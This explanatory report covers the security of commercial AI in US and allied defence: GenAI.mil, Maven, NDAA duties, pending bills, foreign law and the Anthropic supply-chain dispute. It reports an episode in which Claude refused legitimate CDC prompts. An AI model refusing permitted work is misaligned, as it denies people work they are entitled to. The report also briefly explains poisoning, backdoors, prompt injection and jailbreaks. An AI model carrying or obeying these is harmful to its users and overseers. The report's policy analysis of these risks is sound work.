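# Security and reliability of commercial AI in defence: hacking, sabotage, operational failure and assurance

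## How commercial AI reaches military systems and where it can go wrong

Commercial AI in defence means AI models that private companies develop, mostly for civilian customers, and that armed forces buy or rent. Most recent purchases are of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, such as those behind the chat assistants ChatGPT and Gemini. The supplier develops or hosts the model, the integrator is the contractor that builds it into a military system, and the defence user is the armed force or ministry that relies on the system. One company can be both supplier and integrator.

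An army that orders a radar writes the requirements first and can usually inspect production, but a commercial foundation model arrives after the supplier has chosen the training data and settled how the model behaves. Anyone with an account, including a hostile intelligence service, can use much the same model. For reasons like these, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that commercial foundation models give attackers more ways into military systems, and that states may have to keep the two separate.

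The US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, has taken the opposite course, and its officials base their case on capability. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, described the department's earlier tools as "homebrew, bespoke models" from a time when only about 80,000 of its people used generative AI (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*).

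It is harder to determine how much of the resulting danger comes from weak regulation and supplier control than whether the danger exists. Few binding rules govern how suppliers must secure or test these models, but a classifier that misidentifies a vehicle unlike any in its training data would make the same error whatever the law required.

### Adoption since 2025

In 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies were OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic (BGR, *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*). In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini, to its roughly three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It announced a partnership for ChatGPT in February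 2026, when the portal had passed one million users (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). ChatGPT went live only on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

The newest user counts conflict. On 22 September 2026, Mazol put the total at 1.7 million people. A day later, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, gave a figure of up to two million people a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the portal, so the two officials were probably counting different things, and 1.7 million is the safer figure. Mazol also estimated that about half a million people use generative AI nearly every day, which is more useful for judging how far the department depends on the portal.

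Staff have also used the portal to build agents, which are models that can use tools, run code or act on other systems over many steps. An official counted 100,000 of them in April 2026. The War Department's 1 May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives "hundreds of thousands".

That announcement made more commercial AI available for classified work, where the department was already using Anthropic's models. Eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) agreed to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The department grades its cloud networks by Impact Level. Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 for information up to secret, and level 7 for highly restricted data (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). The May agreements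 cover levels 6 and 7.

Outsiders know little about the agreements' terms. Warren (2026), a US senator and a critic of the programme, wrote to the defence secretary in July that the department had given Congress no meaningful details of the contracts or the testing behind them. She added that Reflection had yet to release a model publicly, which would have left independent researchers with nothing to examine. The department itself also seems not to have settled some basic questions. In late October, almost six months after the agreements were made, Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of how vendors should obtain authorisation, network access and customer data on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

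Other defence users buy from the same companies. NATO's Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, and NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in a month, according to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses the same OpenAI programme to defend civilian infrastructure. A European user of an American model depends on two parties it does not control, the supplier and the government whose law binds the supplier.

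### Office assistants, targeting aids and autonomous vehicles

Smith (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* that Michael sorts the department's uses of AI into enterprise, intelligence and warfighting. To assess reliability, it helps more to ask what happens after the model makes a mistake.

A person normally reads an office assistant's output before acting on it. OpenAI describes the military ChatGPT as a tool for summarising policy, drafting procurement papers and preparing compliance checklists, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Some assistants do more specialised work. The developer of one agent said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* that it cut a cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. With these assistants,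 leaks are a larger worry than faulty output. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a technology company that sells security products, described a hypothetical assistant with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans. If asked which units will struggle in the next 60 days, it could produce an assessment more sensitive than any document it drew on.

Decision-support systems and targeting aids are closer to the use of force. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the government owns and the software company Palantir develops. It draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video and radar. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that image classifiers mark possible targets and friendly forces on the screen, and a recommender proposes which weapon to use against which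 target. NATO acquired a version in March 2025. Maven's American users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to Mazol in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to every command on 1 October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, about 340 a day. Tom's Hardware also relayed an admiral's statement that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and a report that some 20 people now match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. Those two claims may not describe the same operation, but if they did, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per recommendation. These figures measure speed and volume and don't include an error rate. Warren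 asked the department how it validates AI-generated targeting information.

In an autonomous vehicle, the model's output directly controls the machine's movement, and a person may not have time to intervene. The US defence budget for 2026 set aside $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft and $1.7 billion for autonomous vessels. An autonomous vehicle may have to run its model on board without a radio link, so the supplier cannot observe or correct a fault. An enemy can also alter the surroundings that the vehicle's cameras and other sensors detect.

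### One model from training data to withdrawal

Several organisations handle a language model before it runs on a military network. The table shows how they usually divide control, but contracts differ and most are not public.

| Stage | Who controls it | What the defence user can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Supplier | Summaries, if the supplier publishes any |
| Training | Supplier | Published test results and the model's answers |
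| Fine-tuning | Supplier and defence user | Its own data, seldom the model's inner workings |
| Hosting | Supplier, cloud company or defence user | Most on its own machines, least on the supplier's |
| Integration | Integrator | Whatever connections and settings the contract opens to it |
| Use | Defence user | Requests, answers and logs |
| Updates and withdrawal | Supplier, or the defence user on an isolated network | Release notes and its own repeat tests |

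Suppliers gather much of their training data from the public web and from data brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues regard the data as the one thing that sets AI apart from other software. The hardware and code are familiar and covered by established reviews, whereas the data takes the place of a specification. When a conventional program misbehaves, an engineer can trace the fault to a line of code and the requirement behind it. For a foundation model, the nearest equivalent is a body of text that is too large for anyone to read and that the customer has never had a copy of.

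Training turns this material into weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model, so access to them is a security matter. Vincent reported in October 2026 that a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require large AI contractors to report who can access the weights, along with any theft or sabotage. The department apparently has no regular account of who has access now.

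Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller, specialised set of data, and it is the first stage at which the defence user has a real share of control. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department has begun early deployments of military-tuned models. Mazol said that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and it has asked Congress to fund government-owned, contractor-operated ones. Attackers can sometimes recover training data just by querying a model, as Khlaaf and colleagues point out, so a model tuned on classified data needs protection as strict as the data itself.

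Hosting arrangements range from the supplier's own servers, where the supplier may handle every request, to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet or to less trusted networks. An air gap keeps most outsiders away from the machines, but it does not change what the model learned before it was installed. US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency have set up a task force on how to run commercial models safely on their most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

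The integrator then connects the model to databases, tools and screens. This can be a large job. In July 2026 the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for integration work on its central data platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Each connection is useful but can also let in bad material. For example, Gemini on GenAI.mil can check its answers against stored Google search results to reduce false statements, but BGR noted that some service members told reporters these results could corrupt the answers.

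The defence organisation has the most control in daily use, but that control is spread over a great many people. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that every new user brings credentials, stored projects and data movements that someone must defend, and that people become less cautious with a conversational tool because it feels ordinary. The argument is plausible, but it rests on how people behave with chatbots elsewhere, and the piece cites no major breach of GenAI.mil.

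Updates give control back to the supplier, which can change a hosted model overnight while the software around it stays the same. The model in service may then no longer be the one tested last month. On an air-gapped network, someone has to carry the new version in, which prevents unexpected changes but also delays repairs. Official permission to operate a system can take even longer, up to 18 months, Stanley said in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, and the department is reviewing the process to shorten it. Withdrawal can be faster. Amid a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the department planned to move all its classified AI work off that company's models by October 2026.

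### Hacking, sabotage and operational failure

Hacking here means unauthorised access or theft. An intruder might copy a supplier's weights, read an officer's stored conversations or take over an account.

Sabotage is deliberate tampering with a system's behaviour or availability. Long before deployment, a saboteur can plant material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves (data poisoning). The misbehaviour may appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger (a backdoor). Other methods require no access to the model. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misreads it, for example by painting a pattern on a vehicle. Prompt injection places instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A saboteur can also flood a service with requests until it stops responding.

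Commercial AI can fail in operation without being attacked. A model may invent a source or encounter conditions unlike those it was trained on, which engineers call distribution shift. The service may also run short of computing power, a shortage Stanley named in September as one of the department's hard problems.

One incident can involve more than one of these. A thief who copies the weights can study them without time pressure to find inputs that fool the model, then use those inputs in the field. Different causes can also look the same to the operator. If a targeting aid labels a civilian lorry as a missile launcher, the reason may be paint applied by an enemy, a poisoned dataset, or ordinary desert light that was missing from the training images. Enemy paint calls for a change of tactics, poisoned data for a supply chain investigation, and unfamiliar light for better training data. Telling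 these causes apart requires logs and records of the training data, and the supplier or integrator may hold both.

Engineers make a related distinction between safety, which is protection against accidents and faults, and security, which is protection against people who intend harm. If a classifier misreads one image in 10,000 under ordinary conditions and is expected to process 100,000 images a day, a safety engineer can plan for about ten errors a day. But an attacker who finds one image that the classifier misreads can present it every time, so the average error rate cannot be used to estimate the danger from an attack.

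A safety weakness can become a route for attack. Protective measures can also work against each other. Isolating a network keeps intruders out but slows fixes for dangerous faults. A supplier that monitors live use to catch malfunctions needs a channel into the system, and an intruder who takes over the supplier's account can use that channel too.

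## Which security rules apply to AI sold to armed forces

Most of the binding American rules on the security of military AI come from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress's annual defence policy law. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, places nearly all its AI duties on the US Department of Defense and leaves the department to pass them on to suppliers through contracts. European law puts more duties directly on the developers of commercial models, but it exempts AI systems that serve only military purposes.

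### Duties in the 2026 defence act

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the US Congress gave the Department of Defense 180 days to adopt a single security policy for all its AI. The policy must address attacks specific to AI, including prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), model extraction (reconstructing a model from its answers) and serialization attacks (hiding malicious code in the file that stores a model). It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A separate report to Congress had to assess the department's current practices, including the risk from AI software that staff use without permission.

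*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the US defence department to create a security framework for any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a defence contract. The framework covers the weights, source code, training data and software used for evaluation. The department must write the framework's practices into its procurement rules. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems, which handle intelligence, weapons and military command. But Congress told the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and it set no date for finishing the framework.

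Section 1532 bars the department from buying or using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, or more generally from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The secretary can waive the ban case by case, for example for research or counterterrorism. The ban reduces the risk that a hostile government controls the supplier, but it does not address the risk of an American model trained on poisoned pages from the public web.

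In the fourth section, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the US Congress created a team under the department's chief AI officer to write a common method for assessing the models themselves. The method must cover performance, test procedures, security and documentation, and the department must apply it to every "major" AI system. A major system is, roughly, one in operational use that has at least 500 users a year and connects to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven would almost certainly qualify. The section gives the department no express right to inspect a supplier's weights or training data, so its assessors may have to rely on the supplier's documents and the model's answers.

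| Due | What the department must do | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the model assessment team | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | Adopt the AI security policy | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Update Congress on the contractor framework | 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report to Congress on current security practices | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the offices that will lead on each area of AI use | 1533 |
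| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment method | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | 1533 |
| No date | Finish the contractor framework and put it into procurement rules | 1513 |

It is unclear whether the department met the four deadlines that fell in June and August 2026. The act requires reports and briefings to congressional committees but does not require publication, so a missed deadline may not become public. Warren's complaint in July and the study that Michael ordered in October give some reason to doubt that the department met them all, but neither proves that it missed one, since it could have adopted a policy on time and applied it badly.

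GenAI.mil's users will have had access to commercial models for two years before the department has to finish assessing them. Just one of these sections could impose detailed security practices on suppliers, and it is the only one without a completion date.

Some smaller provisions could help sooner. The Congressional Research Service lists one that requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. Another stops the defence secretary from abolishing certain red teams without a certification to Congress. These teams attack the department's own systems to find weaknesses.

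### Voluntary reviews and promises

Elsewhere, federal policy depends on the companies' consent. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a framework under which a developer may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a briefing on Washington policy, adds that classified benchmarks will determine which models qualify. Keeping the benchmarks secret may stop attackers from learning what the government tests for, but it also makes the reviews hard to scrutinise. In August, five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "opaque standards", according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration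 On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make such reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before releasing it or substantially changing it. The agency would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer could generally release the model if the government missed the deadline. According to MeriTalk, the review would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model that gave no such help could still be unreliable for a defence user, for example by leaking a unit's deployment plans.

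The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser still, because it has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the president, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An Associated Press headline called it an agreement to "self-police". The signatories also do not closely match the department's list of suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection all have agreements for classified networks but did not sign the accord, while Anthropic signed it and has no such agreement. The external auditor could still be valuable if defence users get to read the findings.

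Among the states, Illinois passed the first requirement for annual independent audits of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq.

### Bills that would make suppliers report

In a May 2026 letter, Senator Jim Banks was still asking when AI companies should have to report incidents to the government (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Gillibrand's June bill, *S. 4656* (US Senate, 2026), would require contractors to report security breaches within three days and worrying model behaviour within seven (Defense One, 2026). It would also require the department to identify the person or chain of people accountable for AI-guided decisions in high-consequence operations.

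Banks and Gillibrand then wrote a narrower bill together, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. They introduced it on 29 September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), which draws on the bill's text. The bill covers companies that have or seek defence contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. A covered company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did, which brings in integrators who build on someone else's model.

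These companies would have to tell the department about their staff vetting, supply chain security and protection against theft of weights, and about any suspected espionage or sabotage. Vincent adds that they would disclose cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report serious national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days.

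The seven days would begin when the supplier discovers that the problem is material. The supplier therefore has some control over when they begin, because it has to study a strange result before it can decide how serious it is. A fixed limit counted from the first observation would remove that control, but it would also lead to many reports of results that turn out to be unimportant.

Banks justified the bill by pointing to the danger of spies inside AI companies. In an October letter that IANS describes in *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he cited a former Google engineer's January conviction for economic espionage and argued that company security programmes could not manage the threat alone. The case shows that an insider at a large, well-funded company could take confidential AI technology. It is weaker evidence for a new reporting duty, because prosecutors convicted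 the engineer under existing law and Banks identified no new espionage incident at a military AI supplier in the letter.

Representative Ronny Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require the department to write guidance on insider threats, but contractors would not have to follow it. A stricter amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would bar contracts for AI-based goods and services unless the contractor first supplied a bill of materials, which is a list of the AI's components. The contractor would have to provide an updated list within 48 hours of a request.

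The most developed proposal is an incident programme in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026. It would require prompt reports to one central official whenever an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or seriously degrades a mission. Near misses and exploitable weaknesses that nobody has yet used would also have to be reported. If a problem needed a department-wide response, the official would require a written plan and proof that the fix was in place before operational use continued. The programme would protect people who report in good faith, including subcontractors' staff, from retaliation.

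A law firm's analysis, *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, notes that the draft defines artificial intelligence but not "AI system". That could cause arguments when the fault lies in software an integrator wrapped around a model. Under the draft, the department would also aim to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. ChatGPT took more than six months to go from announcement to use on GenAI.mil, so the goals of incident reporting and fast deployment could easily conflict.

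None of this was law in early December 2026. The House passed its version of the 2027 act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The two chambers then had to reconcile their texts. The final package was still unpublished when Eastland wrote *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, although she expected it within days. The Banks–Gillibrand bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes an insider-threat reporting duty that Banks worked on as part of the defence act, so the annual act is probably its best route. Until the final text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can say whether that duty or the incident programme survived.

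### Europe, Britain and South Korea

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the broadest AI law that applies to the companies discussed here. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The lawmakers reasoned that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that public international law is a better framework for military AI.

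The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells one system for both civilian and military use, the act applies to the system but not to its military use. The exemption also refers to AI systems, whereas a separate chapter of the act regulates general-purpose AI models, called foundation models here. A developer that offers such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of its training data, even if its customers include a defence ministry.

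The act also requires developers of the most powerful models to test them against attack, protect the weights and the physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties give a European army some indirect protection when it uses the same model as everyone else, but much less when it uses a version trained only for military customers. Incident reports go to civilian regulators, and the act gives defence ministries no right to receive them.

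Britain relies on internal policy. The Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, to assess and document risks throughout a system's life, and to seek approval at a higher level when the risk is greater. These rules apply to the ministry's own people and bind a supplier only when an official writes them into a contract. A supplier with many other customers can refuse those terms. However, the ministry can revise its policy much faster than a parliament can amend a statute.

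South Korea's framework law on AI, which took effect in January 2026, follows the European pattern by exempting AI developed and used solely for national defence or security. In both places, the stricter civilian rules do not cover exclusively military AI, so the armed forces have to set their own.

### Do loose rules make military AI less secure?

Critics of the current arrangements can plausibly argue that, without a duty to disclose, the people who know most about a weakness have a reason to keep it to themselves. Suppose a supplier discovers that a certain kind of document makes its model reveal stored conversations. Telling the defence user could lose it a contract, while saying nothing would do it little harm unless someone else found the flaw. Employees who speak up also run risks. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, was still pending in November 2026,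 according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Research on ordinary software supports part of this. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that public disclosure of a vulnerability made the vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. But a report to the department would be confidential, so it would put less pressure on the supplier than customers and the press would. Software vendors can also usually repair the faulty code, while a flaw in a model's learned behaviour may have no clean fix.

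Long-standing procurement clauses require defence contractors to tell the department within 72 hours about cyber incidents that affect defence information on their systems. Contractors must also report incidents in cloud services they run for the department. These clauses deal with intrusions and do not clearly cover dangerous model behaviour that a supplier discovers in its own laboratory. They also might not cover the theft of model weights from a development network that holds no defence information.

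Accreditation has a similar gap, because none of the checks examines what a model has learned. Before a commercial model runs on a military network, officials review its hosting, including who can log in, whether the data is encrypted and what the logs record. Many contractors must also meet the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's scheme for protecting sensitive information on company systems, although it exempts purchases made up solely of off-the-shelf products. These checks make ordinary hacking harder, but a model with a backdoor would still pass them.

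Independent testing matters even for familiar security controls. In March 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. The company had reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110, but an outside consultant later put it at −142. The case shows how wrong an unchecked self-assessment can be, though not how common such errors are, since it involves one company that prosecutors chose to pursue. This is relevant to AI because suppliers now do much of their own safety testing.

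The same case complicates the argument about liability, because the Justice Department's case relied on binding requirements that MORSECORP had allegedly claimed to meet. A supplier that makes few commitments has fewer that it could be accused of misstating. If the Banks–Gillibrand bill became law, a false 90-day certification could probably expose a company to similar legal action.

People injured by a faulty system have a harder time getting compensation. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch he could not open. In that case, the US Supreme Court gave military contractors a defence against claims of faulty design. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A commercial model may not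 meet these conditions, because the supplier settled the design before the department became a customer. Courts would have to decide whether the defence applies, and suppliers cannot yet tell how much liability they face.

Sellers also play a large part in setting their own standard. The department's security policy must draw on "industry-recognized frameworks", and the department must seek industry's help with the contractor framework. That framework must also draw on publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body. Involving suppliers makes sense because they know more than anyone about how their models fail, but it risks producing a standard that describes what the largest of them already do.

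Strict rules do not guarantee secure systems. The US Government Accountability Office (2018), in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, reported that between 2012 and 2017 testers found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. These weapons were built to government requirements, under far more official control than any chatbot. The findings support independent testing, which exposed the flaws, and a duty to repair them, rather than more rules alone.

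The remaining objection is that delay loses lives and battles. Congress accepted this when it told the department to weigh the harm of slowing AI, and Stanley's figure of up to 18 months to get permission to operate a system suggests that the problem is real. Slow approval can also harm security, because an old model with known faults stays in service while its replacement waits. However, officials have mostly asserted the military harm rather than measured it, and not every duty causes delay. A supplier can report stolen weights within 72 hours without delaying any deployment, whereas compulsory testing before use is much more likely to delay it.

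The claim that loose rules cause insecurity is therefore strongest for theft, tampering and flaws that a supplier knows about but does not disclose. Better access controls, outside tests and reporting duties would plausibly reduce all three. The claim is weak for errors that come from machine learning itself. Regulation could make the department test for these weaknesses but could not remove them. For military AI, there is little direct evidence for or against the claim, partly because the rules have not produced a reliable count of incidents. Without one, nobody can compare incident rates before and after a new requirement. The central programme that would provide the count was still only a proposal in December 2026.

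## Supplier control over a model already in military use

Because suppliers have so few binding duties, a defence user's control over a commercial model depends heavily on what the supplier can still do after delivery. In 2026 a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, brought that question before two federal courts. The courts reached opposite results under different statutes. Their rulings and the evidence behind them provide an unusually detailed public account of how much control a supplier keeps over a model on a military network.

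### Which controls survive delivery

A commercial model's trained refusals come from its weights, so every copy has them wherever it runs. But a model may refuse a legitimate request that resembles a forbidden one, or accept a forbidden request in unfamiliar wording. Many suppliers therefore add filters outside the model that screen requests and answers and can block some.

Usage terms are contractual promises, and they have little practical force unless the supplier can find out what the customer is doing. Updates can change a model's behaviour unintentionally, because a newly trained version may refuse a different set of requests than the old one did. If the supplier suspends an account, access ends at once. If it only withdraws support, an installed copy keeps running but nobody repairs or improves it.

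The table compares typical arrangements, but a contract can change any of them. In a government cloud, a cloud company runs the model on servers reserved for government customers, and the supplier's staff usually have no access to it.

| Supplier's control | Supplier-hosted service | Government cloud | Air-gapped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Outside filters | Supplier can change them at any time | Depend on what the defence user installs | Stay fixed until someone replaces them |
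| Usage terms | Contract, often with monitoring | Contract, with little or no monitoring | Contract only |
| Updates | Supplier decides when | Defence user tests and approves them | Someone must carry them in |
| Account suspension | Immediate | Cloud company may be able to do it | Does not apply |
| Withdrawal of support | Service ends | Model runs on without repairs | Model runs on without repairs |

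A supplier loses its fastest controls over a model on an air-gapped network, unless the software around the model needs a licence that expires. To remove refusals the model learned in training, the defence user would have to train it further, which requires access to the weights and probably the supplier's permission.

### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's two restrictions

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy came to permit foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were in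 force when the department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general rule, directing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. In the same memorandum he called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in the 8 April *Order* (2026) of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the second case.

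Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet dependable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company argued mainly that AI allows kinds of monitoring that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law, though it also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one without these limits.

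Officials replied that decisions about lawful military operations belong to the government. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also objected to how exceptions would work. In a court declaration, he said the company's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get one. He added that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified no step the company took to stop it. But a commander would have good reason to avoid a tool that might require a phone call during an operation, even if the supplier nearly always agreed.

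On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, a ban that government lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

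### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable Claude

In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He called the model a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a declaration on 17 March, he said it was reasonably likely that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. His second declaration, a week later, addressed only the risk from new versions, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

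Anthropic answered that its involvement ended when it handed over the model. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, declared that a deployed copy does not change by itself and that the company could not access it, alter it, shut it down or read users' prompts. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and the cloud companies would test before the department approved it. Claude Gov included a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. The government offered no evidence against this account, and Lin treated it as undisputed.

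That evidence counters the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, but it does not show what the company might train into the next version. In April, the D.C. Circuit had told both sides to explain how Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. The department could decline a new version, but the old one would become more outdated each month. Testing would help, though it can miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

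In 2025 Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to correct the problem. The episode shows that safeguards designed for the public can obstruct legitimate government work. It is weaker evidence that Claude Gov would do the same, because Anthropic had adapted that model for national security users.

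### Two rulings under two statutes

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The designation before her relied on section 3252 of title 10, which Congress enacted out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin concluded that this wording covers hidden hostile acts, and that a company therefore does not become an adversary by openly refusing a contract term.

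She also found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The section requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters listed none. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government's account of the designation's limits is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published on Wiley Connect, reports that the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude to write software for national security systems.

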